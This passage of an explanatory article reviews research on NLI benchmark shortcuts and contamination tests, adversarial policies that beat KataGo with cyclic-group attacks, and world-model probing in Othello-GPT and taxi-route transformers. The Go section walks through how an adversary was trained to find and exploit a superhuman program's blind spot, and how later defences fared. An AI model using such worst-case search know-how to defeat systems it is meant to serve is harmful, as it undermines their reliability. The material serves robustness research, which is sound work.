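| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

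All the models that answer directly, without writing out their reasoning first, kept 36% to 72% of their advantage on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference on MNLI, where the two OLMo models kept 68% and 70%. When the words were shuffled, the six language models with full reported results kept 32% to 52% of their advantage on MNLI but only 2% to 26% on ANLI.

Part of the gap may come from lost information rather than cues. Removing only the numbers reduced the open models' advantage by 2% to 4% on MNLI but by about 30% on ANLI, so ANLI seems to depend more on specific facts. Removing its nouns may therefore destroy more of the information that even an ideal reader would need.

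The altered sentences also made some models favour a single answer. DeepSeek gave its most frequent answer to 52% of intact MNLI items and to 87% of those with the nouns removed. To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each answer's average score over all items before picking the highest. DeepSeek's $R$ on MNLI was 49% with the correction and would have been 22% without it. The scores needed for the correction were unavailable for Mistral, so its 36%, the lowest MNLI figure in the table, may be too low.

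Grok 4.7, the only reasoning model, is an exception. It kept nearly as much of its advantage on ANLI as on MNLI, and with intact sentences it did better on ANLI. Perhaps working through the sentences makes a model less dependent on cues, but the evidence comes from one model, tested on 400 items per task and scored without the correction.

The model's modest MNLI score may also be partly due to the labels. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 MNLI items that another strong model had supposedly got wrong and found some ambiguity in every one.

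### Memorised items or shortcuts

MNLI is old and widely copied, so the language models may have been trained on its test items, a problem called contamination. A model could then produce the memorised label for an item even with the nouns missing. Such memorisation is the main alternative explanation to shortcuts.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested whether language models had already seen the benchmark items in training. They hid a word in each item and asked Qwen to restore it. Qwen often succeeded, but mostly because the same word appeared in the item's other sentence. With those cases excluded, it did about as well on ANLI as on MNLI. They also measured the probability the models assigned to the rarest words in each item, which can reveal familiar text. By this measure, the text most familiar to OLMo was in the first two rounds of ANLI, whose premises come from Wikipedia.

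OLMo's training data is public, so it could also be searched directly. It contained 13-word sequences from the premises of 72% and 71% of items in those two ANLI rounds, but of only 21% of items in MNLI. If familiarity with the premises helped a model when nouns were missing, OLMo should have done better on ANLI than on MNLI.

They then compared items whose premises were in the OLMo data with items whose premises were not. Across the four open models, 7 of 80 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, some in each direction. About 4 would be expected by chance. Madaan and colleagues had also found almost no inflation of NLI scores from overlapping text in two models they trained themselves. But neither search would have found a reworded copy of the benchmark, and the OLMo search used the training data of the previous OLMo version.

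If shortcuts are the explanation, removing the nouns should reduce accuracy less on items that a classifier can solve from the hypothesis alone. This was true of Qwen and both OLMo models on MNLI. The larger OLMo lost 7.5 points less accuracy on these items than on the rest.

The pattern reversed when only nouns and verbs remained, which removed words such as "not" and "never". But GPT-4o showed the opposite effect without nouns, and the other hosted models showed no clear difference. The MNLI results alone are inconclusive for those models.

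### New items with and without the cues

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore made 368 new items that none of the models could have seen. They took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write most of the hypotheses. For 168 items, the writing instructions followed MNLI's. For another 148, the instructions ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 items each paired sentences from different versions of Wikipedia articles. Volunteers labelled all the items without seeing the intended label, and only items on which they agreed with that label were kept.

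The instructions had the intended effect. A negation word appears in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones. A classifier trained on MNLI hypotheses got 65.5% of the MNLI-style items right without the premise, but only 41.9% of the cue-free ones. The table shows the range of $R$ across the language models.

| Words left in the sentences | MNLI-style items | Cue-free items |
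|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

When nouns were removed from the items, all eight language models, including Grok, kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones. The reverse was true for all seven models tested with only nouns and verbs left in. Memorisation cannot explain either result, because the items were new. The reversal makes it unlikely that one set was just easier to reconstruct from fragments.

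This is the best evidence in the study, though the two sets differ in more than their cues. The cue-free hypotheses are longer, for instance, and most items have a label from only one volunteer. Text written by language models also has its own patterns. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could often guess the labels of model-written hypotheses without the premise, and that cues learned from one model's writing worked on another's.

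### Whether the models need the cues

With nouns removed, the same Qwen model kept 63% of its advantage on one benchmark and 29% on the other, while very different models gave similar results on each. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that how much of its advantage a model keeps without nouns is better evidence about the benchmark than about the model. MNLI partly measures how its workers wrote hypotheses, because a program that has learned their habits can score well without relating the two sentences.

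This conclusion depends on the models' scores on intact cue-free items. Models that relied only on the familiar cues should have dropped towards 33% on these items, but all eight scored between 93% and 98%. They could evidently draw the inference by some other means, even though they also used cues when the nouns were missing. Some unknown cue might have helped, and the new items are easier than MNLI's, but the scores are hard to reconcile with models that only react to words such as "never". MNLI could not have shown this, because a model can reach the same score there by using cues or by drawing the inference.

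Doing well on incomplete input can also require real ability. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested six language models on yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies a passage of evidence with each question. Without the passage, the five models with reported results kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. A classifier trained on the wording of the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer, so the models were probably using biomedical knowledge.

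In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave models the answer options of science questions without the questions. GPT-5 still got 56% right on one school-level benchmark. One model picked "car engine" because the other options belonged in a kitchen, and failed when "gas stove" replaced "car engine". More often, models wrote reasoning that used facts about the options or tried to infer the missing question. When they tried to infer the question, their guess matched the real one in 83% of cases where they answered correctly and 9% where they answered wrongly. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer, but these figures suggest that some of the success came from sensible inference.

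A high score from hypotheses alone shows only that a shortcut is available. Testing whether a model relies on it requires items where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, made such items from SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. For the hypothesis that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert, they changed the setting in the premise from a green field to the Sahara.

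A model that ignored the premise would have repeated its old answers and got these items wrong. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI pairs with all their cues, got about 73% of the 300 edited pairs right, while the word-counting model got 16%. RoBERTa had learned to use the premise even though the training data often made this unnecessary. But it still relied on the cues to some extent, and its accuracy was only 42% when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailed one. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and datasets and found that some models trained on complete inputs still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

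## Superhuman Go programs that misjudge encircling groups

Srikanth and Rudinger wrote their test items to contradict cues they already knew about. Researchers can also find failures by training a program to search for them. In the board game Go, researchers trained one program to beat another that plays better than any human. The first program found a weakness that an amateur could then exploit without a computer's help.

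### Capture, life and death

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of the same colour that are adjacent along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and a row of three stones has eight. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy group, the whole group comes off the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

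A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it against correct defence. It usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, since the opponent cannot fill both at once. A group that cannot avoid capture is dead, even while its stones remain on the board. When two players race to capture each other's groups, the group with more liberties usually survives, so a player who misjudges liberties can lose a large group.

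### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo, a free program that David Wu released in 2019, combines a neural network with search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The search then builds a tree of possible continuations, starting from the current position. When it is KataGo's turn in the tree, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

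$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the network's average estimate over the positions explored after $c$, and $\pi(c)$ is the probability it gave to $c$. $S(c)$ is the number of positions explored after $c$, $S$ is the number explored from the position where the choice is made, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second favours moves that the network suggested but the search has seldom tried. On the opponent's turns, the search looks for the moves worst for KataGo. Each pass through the tree, called a visit, adds one position. KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most.

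Search can correct a wrong estimate if it reaches later positions that the network judges correctly, but it helps much less if the network misjudges those too.

KataGo learned by playing against itself, so its training distribution consisted of positions that arise in those games. Training adjusted the network to predict which moves the search would choose and who would win.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

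Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves. It could not see KataGo's weights, but its search could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program, the researchers started training it against an early, weak version of KataGo. They moved on to stronger versions as the adversary began to win, and then gave KataGo more and more search.

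Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, by getting it to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while this could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. When they repeated the training against this version, they got an adversary with a very different strategy. It also beat KataGo without the restriction on passing:

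| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search reduces the weakness but is not a practical fix, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary trained on about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million, and its training used about 14% as much computing power.

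The adversary is a poor Go player, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. *Human games*, the team's account of that match, mentions that the adversary chose its moves as if its opponent were KataGo, which may have made it play worse. But other novices also beat it on a public server.

According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary first builds a group that KataGo surrounds, then surrounds KataGo's stones from the outside. KataGo's stones now form a ring, called a cyclic group, with enemy stones both inside and outside. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring, and the adversary captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

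Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the team, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start that would almost guarantee a human professional the win. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against several more Go programs. The weakness is therefore not limited to one network or one sequence of moves.

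### Why a ring causes trouble

David Wu proposed an explanation in a forum discussion of the attack. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passed information only between nearby points on the board. A natural way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from each stone to the next, adding each stone's own liberties along the way. This works for a line of stones, even one with branches, but in a ring the total returns to where it started and keeps growing. If a ring of 20 stones has six liberties, the total is six after one trip round and 12 after two. The network would then treat a group in danger as safe.

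To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of which points it had already counted. A commenter in the same discussion points out that programmers make this mistake too. If they forget to make a program mark the places it has visited, it may work on branching structures but fail on loops.

The network could do well in training without learning the more complicated rule, because few training positions required it. Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. The almost-solved boards in the sliding puzzle were similarly rare in training.

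Some evidence supports this account. Wu found that the misjudgement consistently disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the group inside remained surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The activity was similar up to layer 25 but differed strongly in a few parts of layer 26. Retraining KataGo on cyclic positions changed the same parts in a similar way. These comparisons help locate the problem but do not show that the network double-counts liberties. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation.

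### Average and worst-case shifts

The adversary's games differ from KataGo's training games, so they are a distribution shift. The adversary learned to produce positions that KataGo handles badly, whereas Recht and colleagues chose the photographs for ImageNetV2, a new test set, without targeting a particular network's mistakes.

Let $L(f,a)$ be the share of games that program $f$ loses to opponent $a$. If $P$ describes how often $f$ meets each opponent, its average and worst-case loss rates are

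$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}\,[L(f,a)]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_a L(f,a).$$

A program's average and worst-case performance can differ greatly. Rings that arise in 0.1% of ordinary games barely affect KataGo's average, but an opponent that can create one in every game may win nearly all of them. An adversary's 97.3% win rate means KataGo's worst-case loss rate is at least about that high. A failed search for an adversary is much weaker evidence about the worst case, because a better search might have succeeded.

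In Scientific American, Wu describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". KataGo's results against people show the difference. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. He had a two-stone head start in each game, while KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. He planned to avoid fights and protect his lead. Pelrine, a much weaker player, had already beaten KataGo after giving it a nine-stone head start.

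### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further against a retrained KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still using a cyclic attack.

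In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. They attacked later versions of KataGo that had trained on many more rings. In each of nine rounds, they also trained a copy of KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against that copy. Finally, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a network in which distant points on the board can exchange information directly. They trained adversaries to beat each finished program.

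| Program under attack | Type of attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
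| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, newly trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it would need to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board forbids the recapture. The network's input includes which moves this rule forbids, but KataGo still makes the mistake.

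The defences helped somewhat. After nine rounds, KataGo nearly always beat the adversaries it had trained against, and the newly trained adversary won only 4% of games once KataGo had 4,096 visits. But the last adversary in the series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, although training it took only 26% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversaries varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. People find these differences subtle and think they hardly affect how hard the ring is to defend, but KataGo's training on some rings did not reliably carry over to others.

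The vision transformer played at about the level of top human professionals. The researchers expected that it might avoid the problem if convolution was the cause, but it had the same weakness. Even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Wu's message-passing account may still explain why convolutional networks fail, but the weakness does not require convolution. The shortage of rings in training could affect either kind of network.

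Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes the misjudgment, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn about positions that neither side creates. A 2025 paper suggests that the failure can also occur without self-play. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, then had each network play the original adversary 720 times from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The ordinary convolutional network lost 70.4% of its games. Large rings are rare in human games too. Some of the losses may have come from weak play in general, since the network was not as strong as the best versions of KataGo.

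Their other network, which alternated convolutional and transformer layers, lost only 23.9%, a large improvement against a known attack. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against this network, and KataGo's first repair had also looked successful until Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against it.

KataGo itself now has a transformer version. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, adopted it in 2026 and reports stronger play with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. These gains in average strength may not make it harder to exploit, since the earlier vision transformer was also very strong but easy to exploit.

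### A missing concept or a rare blind spot

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best Go programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily. On this reading, KataGo lacked the concept of a living group and instead used a rule that matched it in nearly all the games it played, much as the grass rule matched "cow".

The comparison with a classifier that identifies cows by the grass around them is too harsh, because a running total of liberties is closely related to whether a group can survive, while grass has nothing to do with being a cow. KataGo also judges life and death well enough to beat professionals in positions it has never seen. If a programmer wrote a liberty-counting program that failed on loops, the failure would not show that she didn't know what a liberty was.

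A programmer whose Go program misjudged encircling groups could correct it for rings of every size once someone pointed out the mistake. KataGo trained on many rings and still lost to new ones. This is better evidence of a missing concept than its first defeat, because it shows that the network did not learn a general rule even when its training required one. The failure is a matter of degree, since nine rounds of training did make KataGo harder to beat.

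The other reading is that every learned player has rare blind spots that a worst-case search will find. Go is too complex for perfect play, so KataGo must have some weakness, and the passing and gift attacks show that misjudging rings was not its only one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result in a two-player fighting game, where a program trained to exploit its opponents learned to beat every player tested, including some that had trained against varied opponents. On this view, finding a winning attack reveals little about whether KataGo has the concept of a living group, because the same kind of search might also defeat a player that has it.

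Nobody has run such a search on a human expert. It would require a copy of the expert that never learned from defeat, would play a million games and would reveal the moves it considered in any position. One participant in the forum discussion imagined having such unlimited access to a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, and doubted that a win found this way would count as beating him. Human players study an opponent's past games, but the opponent can learn from a loss before the next game.

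The search would probably find some positions in which the expert reliably blundered. Whether those blunders resembled KataGo's would depend on how simple they were and how well the expert could correct them. Tseng and colleagues report that people can easily teach novices to defend against the cyclic attack. If an expert understood the mistake after one explanation but still lost to every slight variation, KataGo's trouble with new rings would be much weaker evidence that it lacks the concept. If the explanation also protected the expert against the variations, there would be a real difference between the expert and KataGo, even though both had started with a blind spot.

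## Taxi routes, Othello and orbits as tests for a world model

KataGo's network receives the whole board. Bhatia's sliding-puzzle network received only a starting board and a list of moves, so it had to work out the current board or manage without it. The same is true of any sequence model, meaning a network trained to predict the next item in a sequence. If its predicted moves are nearly always legal, it may be tracking the state that the earlier moves produced, or it may be using cues that usually lead to a legal move.

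A world model is an internal representation of a domain's states and how they change, which a model uses to produce its outputs. A model that tracks the state has at least part of one. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a looser definition, now common in research on the internals of neural networks, which requires only that the state can be reconstructed from the representation. A representation could meet that definition without affecting what the model does, so experimenters need to test whether the model uses it as well as whether it exists.

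### Reading the Othello board

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight grid. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was a single token naming the square where the disc went, and the training data contained no board or rules. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Its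 error rate on sequences it had never seen was still 0.02%.

They then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a separate, much smaller model trained to predict some feature from a network's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute for a particular input. Here, the feature was whether each square is empty, black or white. If the probe works on new games, the activations contain information about the board.

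The best probe, a small neural network, got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained Othello-GPT. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, got at least 20% wrong.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probe had been trained to predict the wrong labels. The legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move, and that player alternates between black and white. When they labelled the squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" from that player's point of view, a linear probe classified them correctly 99.6% of the time.

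Even this score needs a baseline, because many squares are easy to guess. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probe with a board on which no disc has ever changed colour. The linear probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so the activations reflect the flips as well as who placed each disc. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on Othello and found that they had learned similar features of the board, which means the result does not depend on one network.

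### Changing the board and watching the moves

A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. Even an untrained network's activations retain traces of the input, which is why the probe of that network did better than always answering "empty" (wrong 47% of the time). A flexible probe may also do some of the calculation itself, and later layers may make little use of the information, as happened with the bird's shape in the Waterbirds network.

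Li and colleagues therefore tested how changing the representation affected the model's predictions. They stopped Othello-GPT partway through its calculation and adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour, then repeated the adjustment at each later layer as the calculation continued. If the model uses this representation to choose moves, it should now predict the legal moves for the altered board, even though the list of moves in its input is the same.

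They counted as errors the legal moves the model missed and the illegal ones it predicted. Measured against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. The method worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, where average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler edit, adding a fixed set of numbers that represented "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations.

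These experiments are strong evidence that the model's predictions depend on an internal board, but the board does not fully explain them. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Few squares are empty by then, and most of those are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough to predict them. Editing the board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, which suggests that the model uses both the board and simpler cues.

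### One board or many local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the probes work. But it argues that the network calculates the board using many heuristics, each tied to a small area, rather than a compact version of the rules.

One such heuristic applies when a player places a disc on A4 and the next two squares in the row, B4 and C4, are occupied. Part of the network then shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This shift is wrong if B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers have to correct it.

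The researchers found similar specialisation in how the network predicts moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, each a line of enemy discs that ends in one of the player's own. Units in three of the layers responded to small groups of these patterns, and together they covered 75% of the patterns almost perfectly. Switching off one of these units in the middle layers lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5 points on average and hardly affected other moves. Other units responded mainly to how many moves had been played. This helps with prediction because the corners are never legal in the first few moves.

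The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact procedure, but they thought it more likely that it contains only the heuristics. People who commented on the report doubted that this distinction means much for such a network. An ordinary program checks the squares one after another in a loop, but the same checks spread over many processors running at once would look like a mass of unrelated local rules. Othello-GPT also has only eight layers, so it cannot work through 60 moves one at a time, and it cannot reuse the finished board from one move to work out the next.

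This reply seems largely right. The network could use the local rules to calculate a board, and the editing experiments show that the board then affects the moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which examines such rules in more detail, still describes the model as first updating the board and then using it to predict moves. The heuristics matter more for how far the skill extends. A rule tied to A4 doesn't help on other squares, and the researchers suggest that the model's rare illegal moves may come from unusual positions that its heuristics handle badly. Other researchers have found collections of heuristics in networks that do arithmetic.

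### Two histories that lead to the same place

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested for a world model mainly from a model's outputs. They turned taxi rides in Manhattan into sequences that gave the origin, the destination and then each turn as a compass direction. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

They trained one model on each of three kinds of route between two points: the shortest route, the shortest route after randomly changing the length of each street to imitate traffic, and a random walk. All three models predicted a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. For new pairs of origin and destination, 96% to 99% of their complete routes were legal, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

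A model can score well on legal next moves without tracking anything, though, as Vafa and colleagues show with a simplified version of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns until all are full, and a move is legal if its column has room. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs. A model that picks a column at random, ignoring every earlier move, can go wrong only if at least one column is full. Each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of positions with no full column is

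$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7\approx 99.3\%.$$

The researchers therefore compared longer continuations. The taxi map is a deterministic finite automaton, a system with a finite number of states in which each move leads to exactly one next state. Each state consists of the taxi's current intersection and its destination. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from automata theory, implies that two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both.

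An example town has six intersections, with two-way streets between neighbours. Intersections 1, 2 and 3 run from west to east along the top, and 4, 5 and 6 lie directly below them. A taxi starts at 4 and has to reach 6. It can get to 2 by going east to 5 and then north, or north to 1 and then east. The continuation "east, south, end" is legal after either route.

Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every step a probability above 1%. If a model accepts "east, south, end" after the first history but gives "south" a probability of only 0.2% after the second, it has treated one state as two. The compression score is the share of pairs of histories leading to the same state for which the researchers find no mismatch in 30 continuations sampled from the model.

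The opposite mistake is to treat two states as one. If the taxi has only gone north, it is at intersection 1. "East" is legal at both 1 and 2, so a model that confused them and always predicted "east" would pass the next-turn test at both. But "west" is legal only from 2, and "east, south, end" reaches the destination only from there.

To measure this, let $D$ be the continuations that are legal from one state but not from another, and let $B$ be the shortest of these, whose earlier steps are legal from both. Let $\hat D$ and $\hat B$ be the same sets according to what the model accepts. The two distinction scores are

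$$\text{recall}=\frac{|B\cap\hat D|}{|B|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|\hat B\cap D|}{|\hat B|}.$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection found by a probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
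| Shortest, with altered street lengths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes implied, adding a false street only when a route left the real map. Even for the model trained on random walks, the map included streets with impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. When the researchers put random mistakes into correct routes at the rate the model made them, the map looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors were not just random.

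The practical consequences appeared when the researchers forced detours, replacing some of each model's turns with other legal turns chosen at random but always leaving a possible route to the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
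| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The models trained on shortest routes through Manhattan often could not recover from one wrong turn, although a driver who knew the map could. Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so the training data had no examples of recovering from one.

Two versions of Othello-GPT scored very differently on the same measures. The one trained on random games scored at least 0.98 on all three, and detours hardly affected it. Li and colleagues had trained the other on human championship games, and its compression score was 0.00. When the researchers replaced a tenth of its moves with random legal ones, only 5% of its games stayed legal. The random games covered far more kinds of position, but there were also over a hundred times as many of them, so the difference could be due to variety, quantity or both.

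### A taxi that loses its place

Vafa and colleagues concluded, partly because of the reconstructed map, that even the model trained on random walks was far from having the real street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the inside of that model in *World Modeling in Transformers* and found a mostly accurate map.

For each intersection, they averaged the model's activations over many rides through it and subtracted the overall average. The result was a pattern of activations characteristic of that intersection, called its direction. For 99.6% of intersections, these directions identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time on new rides.

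They tested whether the model used this information by editing its activations. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the destination but required different moves to reach it. When the taxi was at the first, they edited the activations to indicate the second. The model then made the right move for the second intersection in 93% of 200 trials. It never made that move without the edit, and it made it 8% of the time when the edit used the activation directions of randomly chosen intersections.

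The model also represented which streets connect the intersections, though less completely. Given an intersection and a legal move, a probe identified the right next intersection 89% of the time. Another part of the activations encoded the direction of the destination. Removing it left the moves legal but made the model much worse at reaching distant places.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal moves to how the model stores the map. The model represents each of thousands of intersections as a direction in a small part of its activations, so the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Normally the signal for the current intersection stands out. When it weakens, noise can make another intersection's signal stronger, and the model may then predict a move that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Many of these mix-ups between intersections are harmless, because intersections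 with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions.

The signal weakened most when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides met both conditions, compared with 5.4% in the rides used to draw the map. The sliding-puzzle network had a similar gap in its training.

A low compression score can also result from a difficult continuation, even when the model has correctly located the intersection where both histories end. In all 146 pairs of histories that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the model's activations identified the right shared intersection after both histories, yet 94 pairs failed the test. The mismatch arose later, as the continuation led into unfamiliar conditions.

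As a final check, they reinforced the signal for the correct intersection after every move. This raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, the success rate on rides with detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Losing its place explains part of the model's poor performance, but the remaining failures may have other causes, or the correction may have been incomplete. Even with an accurate map, a model that kept losing its place would be of little use to a passenger. Vafa and colleagues were right that the model was unreliable on unusual rides, but wrong to infer from this that its internal map bore little resemblance to Manhattan.

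Their conclusion is better supported for the models trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues compared five models, including two smaller ones trained on random walks.

| Training | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | Next intersection identified | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes, with altered street lengths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
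| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, smaller model | 99.7% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, smaller model also trained to predict its own next internal state | 99.9% | 94.8% | 78.5% |

More varied routes seem to have produced a much better map. The random walks also supplied more data, 91 million sequences compared with 2.9 million for the shortest routes, but quantity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The second model had 31 million sequences and was as large as the third, yet its map was about as poor as the first model's. Random walks reach the same intersection in many ways and leave it by every street, whereas a model trained on shortest routes can do well by learning only the turns that lead towards the destination.

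Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a similar contrast on grids of 16 places. Every grid had new place names, so a model had to learn each layout from the walk in its input. One model learned to continue random walks, and 98.3% of its next steps were correct on larger grids of 25 places. Another learned to find shortest paths after seeing a walk that visited every place once. It was perfect on that task but solved only 3.6% of paths straight across a larger grid.

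The researchers erased the activations for the directions travelled so far to see how the models tracked position. From the eighth of 12 layers onwards, this did not affect the random-walk model's ability to complete a loop, so it had already combined the directions into a position. The shortest-path model depended on the directions in every layer. Further training with random walks as its input raised its score on the straight paths to 78%, but did not remove this dependence. The two original models were trained on different tasks as well as different data, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

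### Predicting orbits without recovering gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained to predict orbits would also learn this force.

The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions on new orbits. They then tested it on a new task.

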